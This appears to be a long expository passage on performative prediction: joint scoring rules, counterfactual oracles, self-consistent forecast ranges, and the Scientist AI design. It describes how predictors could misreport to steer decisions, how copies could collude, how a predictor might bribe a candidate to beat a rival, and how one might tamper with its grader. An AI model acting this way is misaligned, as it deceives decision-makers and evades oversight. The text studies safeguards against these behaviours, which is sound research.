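| First predictor, with care | Second predictor, with care | Hospital's choice | First predictor's pay | Second predictor's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
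| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −1.125 | 1.125 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

A predictor working alone could raise its score from 0.68 to 0.82 by reporting 95%. With an honest rival, it would lose 1.125 by making the same misreport, and the treatment wouldn't change. If both predictors misreport, the hospital withholds the care, but both score zero. Either could then gain 1.125 by switching to 20%, which would lead the hospital to give the care.

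A predictor doesn't benefit from making a bad option look good either. If it reports a 5% risk of death without the extra care, the hospital withholds the care and most of the patients die. Its honest rival, which forecast 90%, then scores better.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this. It assumes there are at least two predictors, that they all know the true probabilities, and that each maximises its own expected pay given the others' forecasts. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would choose with full information, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Predictors have no incentive to misreport the other options, but may also have none to correct errors in the forecasts for those options.

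A predictor still takes a risk by making a badly wrong forecast for an option that would otherwise go unused, because its rival can publish a forecast that makes the option just attractive enough for the decision-maker to choose, and win the comparison. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all options, outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring gives the guarantee. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to create the same incentive by accident.

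In practice, a decision-maker who goes by the more favourable forecast can be misled by a single honest but overoptimistic mistake. With two predictors, averaging the forecasts also works for anyone who ranks options by expected value. With three or more, several predictors that make the best option look bad may outweigh one honest predictor.

Competition also reduces the harm from randomising. Under some mild conditions on how the decision-maker randomises, predictors have a reason to be honest about every option that might be taken. The hospital could therefore choose at random only among treatments it considers acceptable and never have to use a disastrous one.

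The decision-maker can also handle a long list of options by repeatedly splitting it in half, asking what would happen if the search continued in each half, and keeping the better half. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 options.

### What the experiments tested

Hudson tested joint scoring in the simulation described earlier, in which models could learn to steer a choice among eight actions. The simulation had eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. In one version of the test, a model competed with a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. Another version randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

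Unlike a model trained without competition, both versions became more accurate about all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson reports that these differences were statistically significant and remained after several changes to the set-up, including averaging the forecasts and using a quadratic rule instead of the logarithmic one.

A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to steer the decision. Competition with an identical copy removed about as much of this behaviour as cutting the part of the gradient that ran through the decision, as expected given that the two methods produce nearly the same gradients. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed more of the behaviour, and did so faster, than cutting the gradient.

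Competition with an exact copy therefore adds little to an ordinary stop-gradient for a small network trained by gradient descent. Competition should matter more for a predictor that searches for the best-scoring forecast, because a stop-gradient changes only what the model learns, while joint scoring also changes which forecast scores highest. The experiment did not include such a predictor.

### Collusion, unequal knowledge and shared errors

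Two predictors that care only about their pay cannot both profit from colluding, since their payments always add up to zero. Hudson finds that cooperation can even help. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works with any number of predictors if groups can coordinate, because the others can then profit together from one predictor's misreport.

This protection fails if the predictors have goals besides the score. Two systems that preferred that the hospital withhold care could both report 95% and lose no points. Copies of the same model might do this without communicating. If each copy assumes that the other will give the same answer, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* therefore assumes that each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to ensure this.

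Joint scoring is suitable only for systems that can do nothing but forecast. A predictor that can act in other ways could change the outcome to beat its rival. If the rival expects a certain candidate to win an election, the predictor could forecast a win for the opponent and bribe the first candidate to withdraw. Joint scoring would reward this because the predictor would be right and its rival wrong.

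The original incentive returns when one predictor knows more than the other. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing about the hospital's patients and reports 50% for both options. Its quadratic score is always 0.5, so subtracting it from the first predictor's score doesn't cancel any gain from influence. If the first predictor is honest, the hospital gives the extra care and the predictor's net score is 0.18.

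If the first predictor reports 95% with extra care and 90% without, the more favourable forecast is now 50% for both options. Extra care appears to make no difference, so the hospital saves it for other patients, and the first predictor scores 0.32. Pairing a well-informed auditor with one who has seen only the public accounts could fail in the same way.

Hudson searched for a joint rule that would work when predictors have private information and now doubts that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the decision-maker's choice reveals something about the other predictors' reports. Letting predictors revise their public forecasts repeatedly might bring their beliefs together, but they could misreport early on to mislead their rivals. Hudson has not proved that repeated revision would work.

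A simpler arrangement can work even when one predictor knows more than the other. The first predictor recommends an option and earns a higher reward for a better result. The second forecasts the result of that recommendation and is scored with a proper scoring rule. The second predictor can't affect which option is chosen, so it has no incentive to steer the choice. But the first predictor's reward depends on someone's rating of the result, so it has an incentive to influence that rating.

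Using two copies of one model gives the predictors equal knowledge, but it also means they share every error. Suppose both copies correctly predict a 90% risk without extra care but wrongly predict a 95% risk with it. The hospital withholds the extra care, outcomes match the 90% forecast, both copies score zero, and the error goes unnoticed. Joint scoring works best when the predictors have the same information, but their agreement is then weak evidence that the forecast is correct. The hospital would have to try the extra care or bring in a predictor with different information to find the error.

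### Leaving out what matters

Honest forecasts can also mislead if they group together outcomes that the decision-maker would want to distinguish. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a choice between keeping old software and installing an update. The old software has a 30% chance of failure and the update has a 25% chance, so the update looks safer. But the chance of a major failure is 5% with the old software and 20% with the update.

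The competition also extends to the choice of outcomes. One predictor proposes a simple list, and the other may split an item into smaller parts. If the split changes the decision, the second predictor wins and the first pays a penalty. The first therefore has a reason to keep the list short but include every distinction that would change the decision. As before, the payments add up to zero, and the proofs assume that both predictors have the same beliefs.

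In a test with images of handwritten digits, a model learned to reveal only 34.9 of 784 pixels on average, and a second model still identified more than 98.5% of the digits. Hudson and colleagues also had language models propose tests to help a judge choose between two computer programs. Training reduced the number of tests for six of eight models, and accuracy fell significantly for only one. These results suggest that competition can produce short, useful summaries. Neither experiment let predictors influence outcomes, so the results don't show whether competition stops them from doing so.

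### Several correct forecasts

Two predictors can also compete over a single public forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes the first predictor's forecast of a bank run, and the second predictor then submits its own privately. If the published forecast is 100%, the second predictor can answer 94.6%, the true risk after publication, and the first predictor loses about 0.006. If the published forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%, the first predictor loses nothing.

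*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* proves that predictors in this arrangement will settle on a correct forecast if one exists, but will have no preference if there are several. The newspaper has to decide in advance whose forecast it will publish, because the guarantee can fail if it picks one at random. Hudson calls the arrangement second-best and warns that the result "could still be disastrous", since neither predictor has a reason to prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%.

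The exponential rule favours one of the newspaper's correct forecasts, but for a reason unrelated to the bank's welfare. With K = 25, the best-scoring forecast is about 94%, which produces a 92.5% risk of a run. If the newspaper applied the same rule to the probability of no run, the best-scoring forecast of a run would be 8%, which would produce a 9.3% risk. Both forecasts are within two percentage points of the risk they produce, but applying the rule to the probability of a run leads to about 83 more runs per 100 banks than applying it to the probability of no run.

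## Counterfactual questions and answers given as ranges

Competing predictors can give the newspaper a correct forecast of a bank run, but they can't determine whether it should print 10%, 60% or 90%. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that leaving the choice to the AI system would mean relying on its values, which people hoped to avoid by using a system that only answers questions. Two proposals take the choice away from the system. One is to ask it what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which makes the baseline risk the only right answer. The other is to replace the single forecast with a range calculated by a fixed rule.

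### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their design a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can do nothing but answer questions. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The system writes down its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast. The chance of this is small, say 1%.
3. If the draw doesn't hide it, the operators shut the system down with a score of zero, and only then read the forecast.
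4. If the draw does hide it, nobody ever reads it. A program stores the forecast, waits for the outcome and grades it with a proper scoring rule.

The score is therefore I × S(p, y), where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 for a hidden forecast and 0 for any other. Since a hidden forecast can't change the outcome, the system earns its best average score by reporting the baseline risk.

Consider the company with a baseline risk of 20% and α = 0.25, for which the ordinary quadratic rule rewarded a forecast of 5%. If the draw hides 1% of forecasts, the average score is

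0.01 × [0.68 − 2(p − 0.2)²].

A forecast of 20% now earns an average score of 0.0068, and a forecast of 5% earns 0.00635. Publishing 5% would still lower the risk to about 16%, but that doesn't raise the system's score, because it scores zero whenever people read its forecast.

Multiplying by 0.01 also makes the average penalty for any misreport 100 times smaller. The design removes the reward for influence, but it would do little to restrain a system that aimed to make the company fail for some other reason. It also depends on the grading program being secure, since a system that could tamper with its grades could score well without forecasting well. The design does not depend on rewards, however. Armstrong (2019) writes in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a sequence predictor, which just predicts what comes next, can answer the same counterfactual question.

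### What hiding costs

At a 1% hiding rate, only about 100 of every 10,000 forecasts for companies like this one would be scored, and about 20 of those 100 companies would fail. An estimate of the baseline risk from so few cases would typically be off by four percentage points. Cutting the typical error to one point would take 1,600 scored cases, which would require 160,000 forecasts.

Hiding auditors' warnings at random would separate the effect of publication from the auditors' private information, which the bankruptcy studies could not do. If a regulator had hidden 1% of the audit opinions in the American sample that Papakostas and colleagues used, about 15 of the 1,535 going-concern warnings would have stayed secret. Chance alone would typically shift the failure rate of 15 companies by about 10 percentage points. Hiding half the warnings would let researchers detect an inducement effect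 of five or six percentage points, but it would keep nearly 770 warnings from lenders and shareholders.

Even if a regulator allowed this, lenders would take a report with no warning for a clean one, so the researchers would be measuring the risk after lenders had been reassured, not the risk without any signal. An AI forecast published alongside the audit report would be easier to withhold because no rule requires it, and lenders could learn that forecasts are left out at random and that a missing one tells them nothing about the risk.

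Hospitals could use a similar method to keep their risk scores up to date. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a hospital give no score to a random group of patients and retrain the model only on them. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Retraining on women whose doctors had seen the score would make high-risk women look safer than they are, because many of them would have taken aspirin.

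For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that the best size for the unscored group is about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second method gives about 13,300. Women in this group would get ordinary care, but without the score, doctors would miss more of those who need aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that this looks ethically doubtful, but they argue that every alternative they considered leaves the whole population with a worse score. They accept that the approach is unsuitable where it would be intolerable for even one patient to go without a score. Under their assumptions, a population 100 times larger needs an unscored group only 10 times larger, so a smaller share of patients goes unscored.

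### How hidden answers leak

When a draw hides the answer to an important question, people will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If people ask a second oracle, the first might predict that they will, and would then forecast a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think users would break the rule in practice, perhaps by rewording the question, which would mean that the scored cases no longer measure the baseline.

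The problem of several correct forecasts can return when two organisations use counterfactual oracles, even though each system ignores its own influence. Suppose two newspapers each have such an oracle, and each system assumes that depositors will read only the other newspaper's forecast. Each system will keep revising its forecast in response to the other's, and the forecasts will move towards 10% or 90%, as the single newspaper's daily updates did. Only the fixed points are stable answers for the pair.

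Rubi and Johannes suggest that a system could instead predict what would happen if a much simpler forecaster took its place. This gives a single answer and stops the endless exchange of forecasts, but the answer depends largely on which simple forecaster is chosen. The system would report 24.6% if the simple forecaster always announced a 30% risk, and 71.8% if it always announced 70%.

The counterfactual design also limits what people can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when the draw hides the answer, because otherwise there is no outcome to grade the answer against.

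### When the baseline is the number to have

Heitzig objects that people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer, and once they have read it, they are no longer in the world it describes. In his start-up example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if nobody makes a forecast, but announcing "40%" lowers it to 31%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same error in their own experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, grading it only when its forecast was hidden. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a baseline profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the network's forecast of 6 was published. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for that company. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

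The baseline is still the right number for someone deciding whether to intervene. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) argue in *Prediction meets causal inference* that a doctor considering a treatment needs to know the patient's risk without it. They discuss QRISK3, a British model that predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins at the start, but some began taking them later. The model's figures are therefore lower than the untreated risks, and a doctor who confused the two might not prescribe statins to patients who needed them. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) adds that doctors often defer or repeat such decisions, so they need a new estimate of the untreated risk each time.

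A correct public forecast can be worse for the patient than an incorrect one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors give treatment in proportion to the score, up to the full amount at 60%. A score of 30% then leads to half the treatment and a risk of 30%, so the score is correct. A score of 50%, the patient's risk without treatment, leads to more treatment and cuts the risk to about 17%. The patient is better off with the second score, even though it looks far too high when compared with the outcome.

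Hiding a forecast from doctors shows the risk under their usual practice, which may differ from the risk without treatment. If a pneumonia forecast were hidden, for example, doctors would still treat asthma patients aggressively, so the outcomes would not show how much danger those patients would be in without that care. A hospital considering less aggressive treatment needs separate forecasts of the risk with and without it.

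The baseline therefore suits a hospital or a central bank, which can decide how to respond once it has the number. A depositor reading the newspaper instead needs to know the risk after all the other depositors have read it too.

### The smallest set that survives being read

Heitzig instead proposes announcing a set of probabilities that remains correct after people read it. The function f(C) gives the probability of the event after the system announces the set C. If the system announces nothing, C is empty, so f(∅) is the baseline probability.

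It would be easy to find a set that merely contains the resulting probability, since "somewhere between 0% and 100%" always does. Heitzig asks for more, because readers may narrow a set down. A depositor told "10% to 30%" may remember only the 30%. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(D) : D ⊆ C},

where D stands for any part of C, including the empty set and the whole of C. So whichever part of the answer people act on, the resulting probability is in the set, and the set contains no other values.

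The central bank that lends only when the published risk is at least 50% makes a good test, because no single forecast can be correct there. The strongly self-consistent answer is the pair {10%, 70%}, the risks with and without a loan:

| What the central bank acts on | Loan? | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | No | 70% |
| 10% | No | 70% |
| 70% | Yes | 10% |
| Both figures | Depends on the bank's rule | 10% or 70% |

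The system can find this pair step by step. It starts with the empty set. Announcing nothing would produce a risk of 70%, so the next set is {70%}. The system then considers every subset of {70%}. Announcing nothing would again produce 70%, and announcing 70% would produce 10%, so the new set is {10%, 70%}. Another round adds no new values, so the search stops.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set always exists. It applies because enlarging a set keeps all of its old parts, and so can only add possible responses. In the proof, a set is called sealed if it contains the response to each of its parts. The full range from 0% to 100% is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. The values that all sealed sets share also form a sealed set, which is the smallest. Every value in this smallest set is a response to one of its parts, because removing any other value would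 leave an even smaller sealed set, so the set is strongly self-consistent.

The theorem doesn't require responses to be continuous, so it applies to the central bank case. The smallest set is also unique, so the system doesn't have to choose between sets. If nobody reacts to forecasts, the set contains only the baseline.

The pair {10%, 70%} still gives the central bank less information than separate forecasts with and without a loan would, because it doesn't show which figure goes with which option.

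### A range from the baseline to a fixed point

For most questions, the search is much harder. A set of just 16 values has 65,536 subsets. The search may never finish, although it approaches the answer if responses are continuous and the set includes its limiting values. The result can also be awkward to report. In Heitzig's start-up example, the smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values such as 31% and 40%.

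Heitzig therefore also considers answers that must be intervals, and proves a result about them under two assumptions. The first, monotonicity, is that the response is continuous and that raising a single published forecast never lowers the resulting probability. The second is that the response to a published range never falls outside the responses to the individual values in it. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated updating from the baseline would reach. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, it would run from 6 to 10.5.

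In the bank-run example, suppose the baseline risk is 30%. Publishing 30% would produce 24.6%, publishing that would produce 19.5%, and further updates would give 15.5%, 12.7% and eventually 10%. The newspaper therefore prints "10% to 30%". If the baseline is 70%, updating leads up to 90%, and it prints "70% to 90%". (The response curve falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7%, but that doesn't affect either range.)

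For a baseline of 55%, with stable fixed points at 10% and 90%, the correct interval is 10% to 55%. Stretching the range to the nearer fixed point, 90%, would not work, because if readers of "55% to 90%" focused on the 55%, the risk would be 53.8%, just outside the range.

Monotonicity rules out self-defeating forecasts, such as those in the election where confident predictions keep the favourite's voters at home. A smallest interval still exists for such forecasts, but it no longer ends at a fixed point. If the second assumption holds, the interval for a baseline of 90% runs from 64%, the chance of winning after a forecast of 90%, to 90%. This interval contains the only correct single forecast, 78%.

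The answer also changes abruptly near a tipping point. At a baseline of 59%, the newspaper would print "10% to 59%", and at 61% it would print "61% to 90%", so a two-point error in estimating the baseline could reverse the message. At exactly 60%, the range shrinks to a single figure, which looks like the most confident answer even though a forecast of 60% is unstable.

Heitzig offers an even-handed variant that avoids this, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every forecast that would be correct on its own. For the bank, the variant runs from 10% to 90% whether the baseline is 30% or 70%. For the founder, it includes the 90% chance of success that a confident announcement could bring about, which the smallest set leaves out. Heitzig defends leaving it out because someone who starts from the baseline would never reach it by updating. That describes updating fairly,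 but the founder might reasonably want to know that a single announcement could lead to a better outcome.

### Readers still have to act on something

A range can't tell a depositor whether to withdraw. Some readers will act on the midpoint, and nervous ones on the highest figure. The bank's response function covers only single forecasts, but if readers treat a range as a single figure, it gives the following risks:

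| Baseline risk | Published range | Risk if readers act on the midpoint | Risk if readers act on the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 30% (smallest) | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| 70% | 70% to 90% (smallest) | 82.1% | 90% |
| 30% or 70% | 10% to 90% (even-handed) | 47.6% | 90% |

Every resulting risk is inside its range, so all three answers are correct, but their effects are very different. If readers act on the midpoint, choosing the even-handed rule over the smallest range causes about 32 more runs per 100 banks when the baseline is 30%, and about 35 fewer when it is 70%. Neither rule depends on whether runs are harmful.

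Heitzig's method takes the choice away from the AI system and gives it to whoever picks the rule. This improves safety, because a system can't learn to exploit a choice it doesn't have and anyone can inspect a rule fixed in advance, but it doesn't make the forecast neutral. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a different approach, the Scientist AI design, which keeps single forecasts and has a separate part of the system select among fixed points by explicit, audited criteria. It seems better for the newspaper to openly prefer 10% than to print "10% to 90%" to be fair and leave frightened readers to act on the 90%.

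Wide ranges are also hard to prove wrong. If the newspaper printed "10% to 90%" for 100 similar banks, anything from 10 to 90 runs would fit. Readers couldn't tell whether the range came from careful analysis or a lack of information.

The method's greatest practical weakness is that the system must predict how depositors would respond to every possible range. With endpoints in whole percentages, there are 5,151 ranges, counting single figures. Heitzig's two assumptions reduce this to predicting responses to single forecasts, but a newspaper that publishes only ranges would never observe those responses. Heitzig lists how to estimate responses to unpublished answers among his open questions.

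He proposes training a network to predict the outcome after any announcement, grading it on what happens, and using a separate search to find the range. Training then doesn't reward the network for steering, as long as no gradient flows back through the search. But outcomes test only the network's predictions about announcements that people read. If it was wrong about the others, it could shift the published range without anyone noticing, much as the predictor steered the company's owner by misreporting a rescue plan that nobody tried. The newspaper could check by publishing single forecasts for a few randomly chosen banks, and it could withhold some answers to measure the baseline. But it should not publish those single forecasts if one of 90% can start a run.

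## Controlling training, release and evaluation

Heitzig's method fixes in advance how a system turns its predictions into an answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes the Scientist AI design, which also restricts how the system learns and when it may answer. A Predictor estimates probabilities, and separate software called the Scaffold selects which to release. The paper offers requirements and mathematical arguments for such a system, but not a working version.

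### Training with no stake in the outcome

The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by updating some initial beliefs (the prior) on those records. The records distinguish measurements from claims. If a newspaper reports that a bank is insolvent, the record includes only the fact that the newspaper reported it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the report is true.

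Consequence-invariant training means that developers never reward or select a model for the effects its released predictions have on the world. They may not adjust the Predictor based on what happened after its forecasts came out. When they choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, they must compare them on the fixed records and not by how accurate each one proved in use. A firm that tried ten versions in ten regions and kept the most accurate one would break this rule.

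The Predictor may still learn to predict the consequences of a forecast. Training can penalise it for misjudging how depositors would react to a forecast of 90%, but not for causing a bank run.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically, in terms of swapping futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior. Training should treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a number goes up or down by one each round, and any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go up makes itself true. A Predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct. But a Predictor that satisfies the swapping rule must treat "up from 3" and "down from −3" alike, so it can't push the number upwards from both places. It could still steer the number towards zero,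 because zero is its own mirror image.

This protects a bank less than it protects the number in the example. A bank run and a calm week differ in likelihood and consequences, so there is no simple way to swap them. Most of the bank's protection has to come from the plain ban on rewards and from the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between the ban and its mathematical version is still an open question.

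### Treating release as an intervention

The Scientist AI design requires the Predictor to treat the release of its own forecasts as an intervention, not as evidence. If a careful newspaper prints a 90% risk of a bank run, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. But if an editor simply sets the figure to 90%, it isn't evidence about the bank's loans, though depositors may still panic. Setting a forecast can therefore change the Predictor's estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. Bankruptcy researchers similarly need to separate an auditor's private information about a company from the inducement effect, in which the auditor's warning itself helps cause the bankruptcy.

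A released forecast q for an event y should then satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability, x is the information it has, and "do" marks an intervention. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate of the response function in place of the true one. To help the Predictor learn how people respond, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to its training records. Depositors may not react as people do in such cases.

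When several forecasts satisfy the condition, the Scaffold selects one using explicit criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. For the newspaper with correct forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, it would select 10%, and a regulator could read the rule that favors a calm bank.

If no forecast is correct, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but this could lead to more harm. In the central bank example, a bank with a published risk of at least 50% gets a loan and has an actual risk of 10%, while any other bank has a risk of 70%. A forecast of 49.9% would be off by about 20 points and one of 50% by 40, so the Scaffold would publish 49.9% and the bank would get no loan. If the Scaffold instead chose the forecast that led to the least harm, it would publish 50%, even though that is less accurate.

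### When the system stays silent

Before releasing a forecast, the system compares the predicted probability of a specified harm, H, with and without the release. It withholds the forecast if

logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | release nothing) ≥ α,

where logit means the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a threshold that the designers choose. With α = 0.4, the system could release a forecast that raised the risk of a run from 10% to 14%, or from 50% to just under 60%. A fixed threshold therefore allows the most added risk in borderline cases, where warnings are also likely to do the most damage.

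Harm can also build up over many releases. If 100 forecasts each raised a bank's risk of a run from 10% to 14%, they would cause about four extra runs, even though no single forecast crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the total harm stays within a chosen limit.

They also warn that the rule treats silence as the safe option. Suppose a company has a 70% risk of failure, and a warning would prompt a rescue that cuts the risk to 10%. The rule would allow the warning but not require it, because the rule counts only the harm that releasing a warning adds.

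Silence can also alarm people. If a newspaper normally publishes a figure for every bank but leaves one out whenever the figure might start a run, depositors will learn that a missing figure signals a possible run. A good Predictor would include this reaction when estimating the risk of a run if the newspaper publishes no figure, but the newspaper would then have no safe fallback.

### What the safety bound covers

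The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that the system, even with its withholding rule, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answered. The theorem states that

ν(A) ≤ C × R.

Here ν(A) is the chance that the Predictor is dangerous at any given step of training. If randomly initialised, untrained Predictors are grouped so that each group has similar scores on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, ν(A) would be at most one in a million.

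The result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small, and nobody can compute either directly. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each mistake had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

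Mistakes by a neural network are rarely independent, however. One general tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm could produce all 10,000 errors, and that tendency might not be rare. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the illustration is only a heuristic, but R is still unknown. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small.

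The argument for a small C is more persuasive. If training never rewards harmful consequences, it does not directly select for Predictors that cause them. It could still select for them by accident, for example if the same shortcut improved the training score and hid a certain kind of danger.

The theorem is also a poor fit for the bank-run problem. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need large or coordinated errors, but a single forecast can start a run. They exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents built around a Predictor. They also do not show that the available records are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

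### When the next version learns from the results

The ban on learning from consequences applies within each training run. Developers may later add the outcomes to a larger set of records and train a new version on those records. The new version is not rewarded for what the old one caused, but the outcomes can still introduce errors into its predictions.

Suppose the old version forecast a 90% risk of a run for weak banks, and many of them had runs. The new version has to estimate how many of those runs the forecasts caused. Developers can save all the information the old version used, so they can avoid the problem that private information creates for auditors. But if the old version always gave the same forecast for the same information, the records don't show what would have happened to a similar bank under a different forecast.

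Successive versions can supply some of that variation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses outcomes that equal a stable part plus a fixed multiple of the forecast, and shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to find both. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the forecast fell from 60% to 40% and then to 30%. The second fall was half the first, so each one-point change in the forecast changes the risk by half a point. The stable part is 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10 points, and the correct forecast is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. Developers could publish that figure instead of waiting for the forecasts to settle.

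This works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession added five points to every company's risk before the second round, the forecasts would go from 60% to 40% to 35%. The same calculation would then estimate the influence at half its true value and put the correct forecast at 33%, when it should be 30%.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when forecasts very strongly influence outcomes. The penalty preserves the pattern of the predictions but changes their level. In the same example, a penalty as heavy as the ordinary error term would lead to a forecast of 6.7% and an actual risk of 13.3%. That might be acceptable for ranking videos, but it would be a poor way to report a company's risk of failure.

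Outcomes among existing users may also be a poor predictor of outcomes among other people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. A new version could then look accurate on a firm's current customers but fail on new ones.

If a company kept the designs whose forecasts were most accurate in use, it could again favour models that influence outcomes, and do so more directly. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection led small learners to exploit their influence. The ban on selecting checkpoints by later accuracy should therefore extend to whole designs. Developers could instead compare designs on historical records or on forecasts that nobody read.

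### Measuring what a release does

Accuracy after release can't show that a forecast was harmless, since a hospital model can stay accurate while its use kills patients. The operator also needs a record of the baseline risk, which it can get by withholding some forecasts at random. Suppose three systems each forecast an average failure risk of 20%:

| Failure rate, forecasts withheld | Failure rate, forecasts released | Average effect of release |
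|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | None |
| 20% | 10% | Prevents failures |
| 10% | 20% | Causes failures |

Anyone who only compared the released forecasts with the outcomes would find that the system that causes failures is perfectly calibrated on average, and that the system that prevents them forecast twice the actual failure rate. The operator therefore has to track how many companies fail, as well as whether the forecasts match the failure rate. It should also record what lenders or doctors did after reading each forecast, because that helps explain any difference.

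In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test that researchers can run before training a model, by assigning predictions at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. For banks, this would mean publishing false alarms. Randomizing whether to release a genuine forecast would be more acceptable, and would also measure the effect of releasing the forecast compared with releasing nothing.

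Suppose 10% of companies fail when their warnings are withheld, and releasing the warnings raises that to 15%. The number of companies needed in each group is about

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05² ≈ 680.

The 7.85 reflects a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The formula that Gower-Winter and Krempl derive gives 336 per group, but a trial of that size would detect the rise only about half the time. Smaller effects need far more cases:

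| Failure rate after release, if 10% when withheld | Cases needed in each group | Extra failures per 10,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 15% | 680 | 500 |
| 12% | 3,800 | 200 |
| 11% | 14,800 | 100 |

If an AI system made a million such forecasts a year, and each raised the chance of failure by one percentage point, it could cause 10,000 failures a year. Its operator would have more than enough cases to detect an effect this small, but auditors issue too few warnings to do so.

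The two groups don't have to be the same size. If the operator withheld only one warning in ten, it could detect the rise from 10% to 15% by withholding about 330 warnings and releasing about 2,940. That would halve the number of companies whose warnings stay hidden, but the trial would need more than twice as many companies in total.

This kind of trial measures an average effect, which can be close to zero even if the forecasts ruin some companies and rescue others. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of company to compare separately, and each comparison would need its own large sample. They would also have to wait a year to learn whether one-year forecasts had changed anything.

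### Why releasing half the forecasts can mislead

Releasing forecasts in only some cases may change how people use them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to detain people before trial saw a computer-generated risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. If judges start relying on scores only after seeing them in 60% of cases, for example, this experiment would find no effect even if showing scores in every case would have a large one.

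The error can also go the other way. A doctor may respond to every alert when there are two a day, but not when there are twenty. Researchers can check for both problems by varying the share of cases in which each judge or doctor receives a forecast. Lenders pose a harder problem, because many may read the same warning and react to one another.

### The case against withholding warnings

Withholding a warning leaves someone exposed to a danger that the forecaster knew about. For example, a supplier might lose money by extending credit to a company the day after the forecaster withheld a warning about it. Writing about medical scores, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that everyone gets a worse score if there is no group whose scores are withheld. That is a good argument if the score needs regular updating, but the supplier would still bear the loss.

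Withholding warnings from some companies is also easier to justify when nobody knows beforehand whether releasing them does more good than harm. If release does more harm, the companies whose warnings are withheld are better off. This justification weakens as results come in, so a trial should have a rule for stopping once one group is clearly doing worse.

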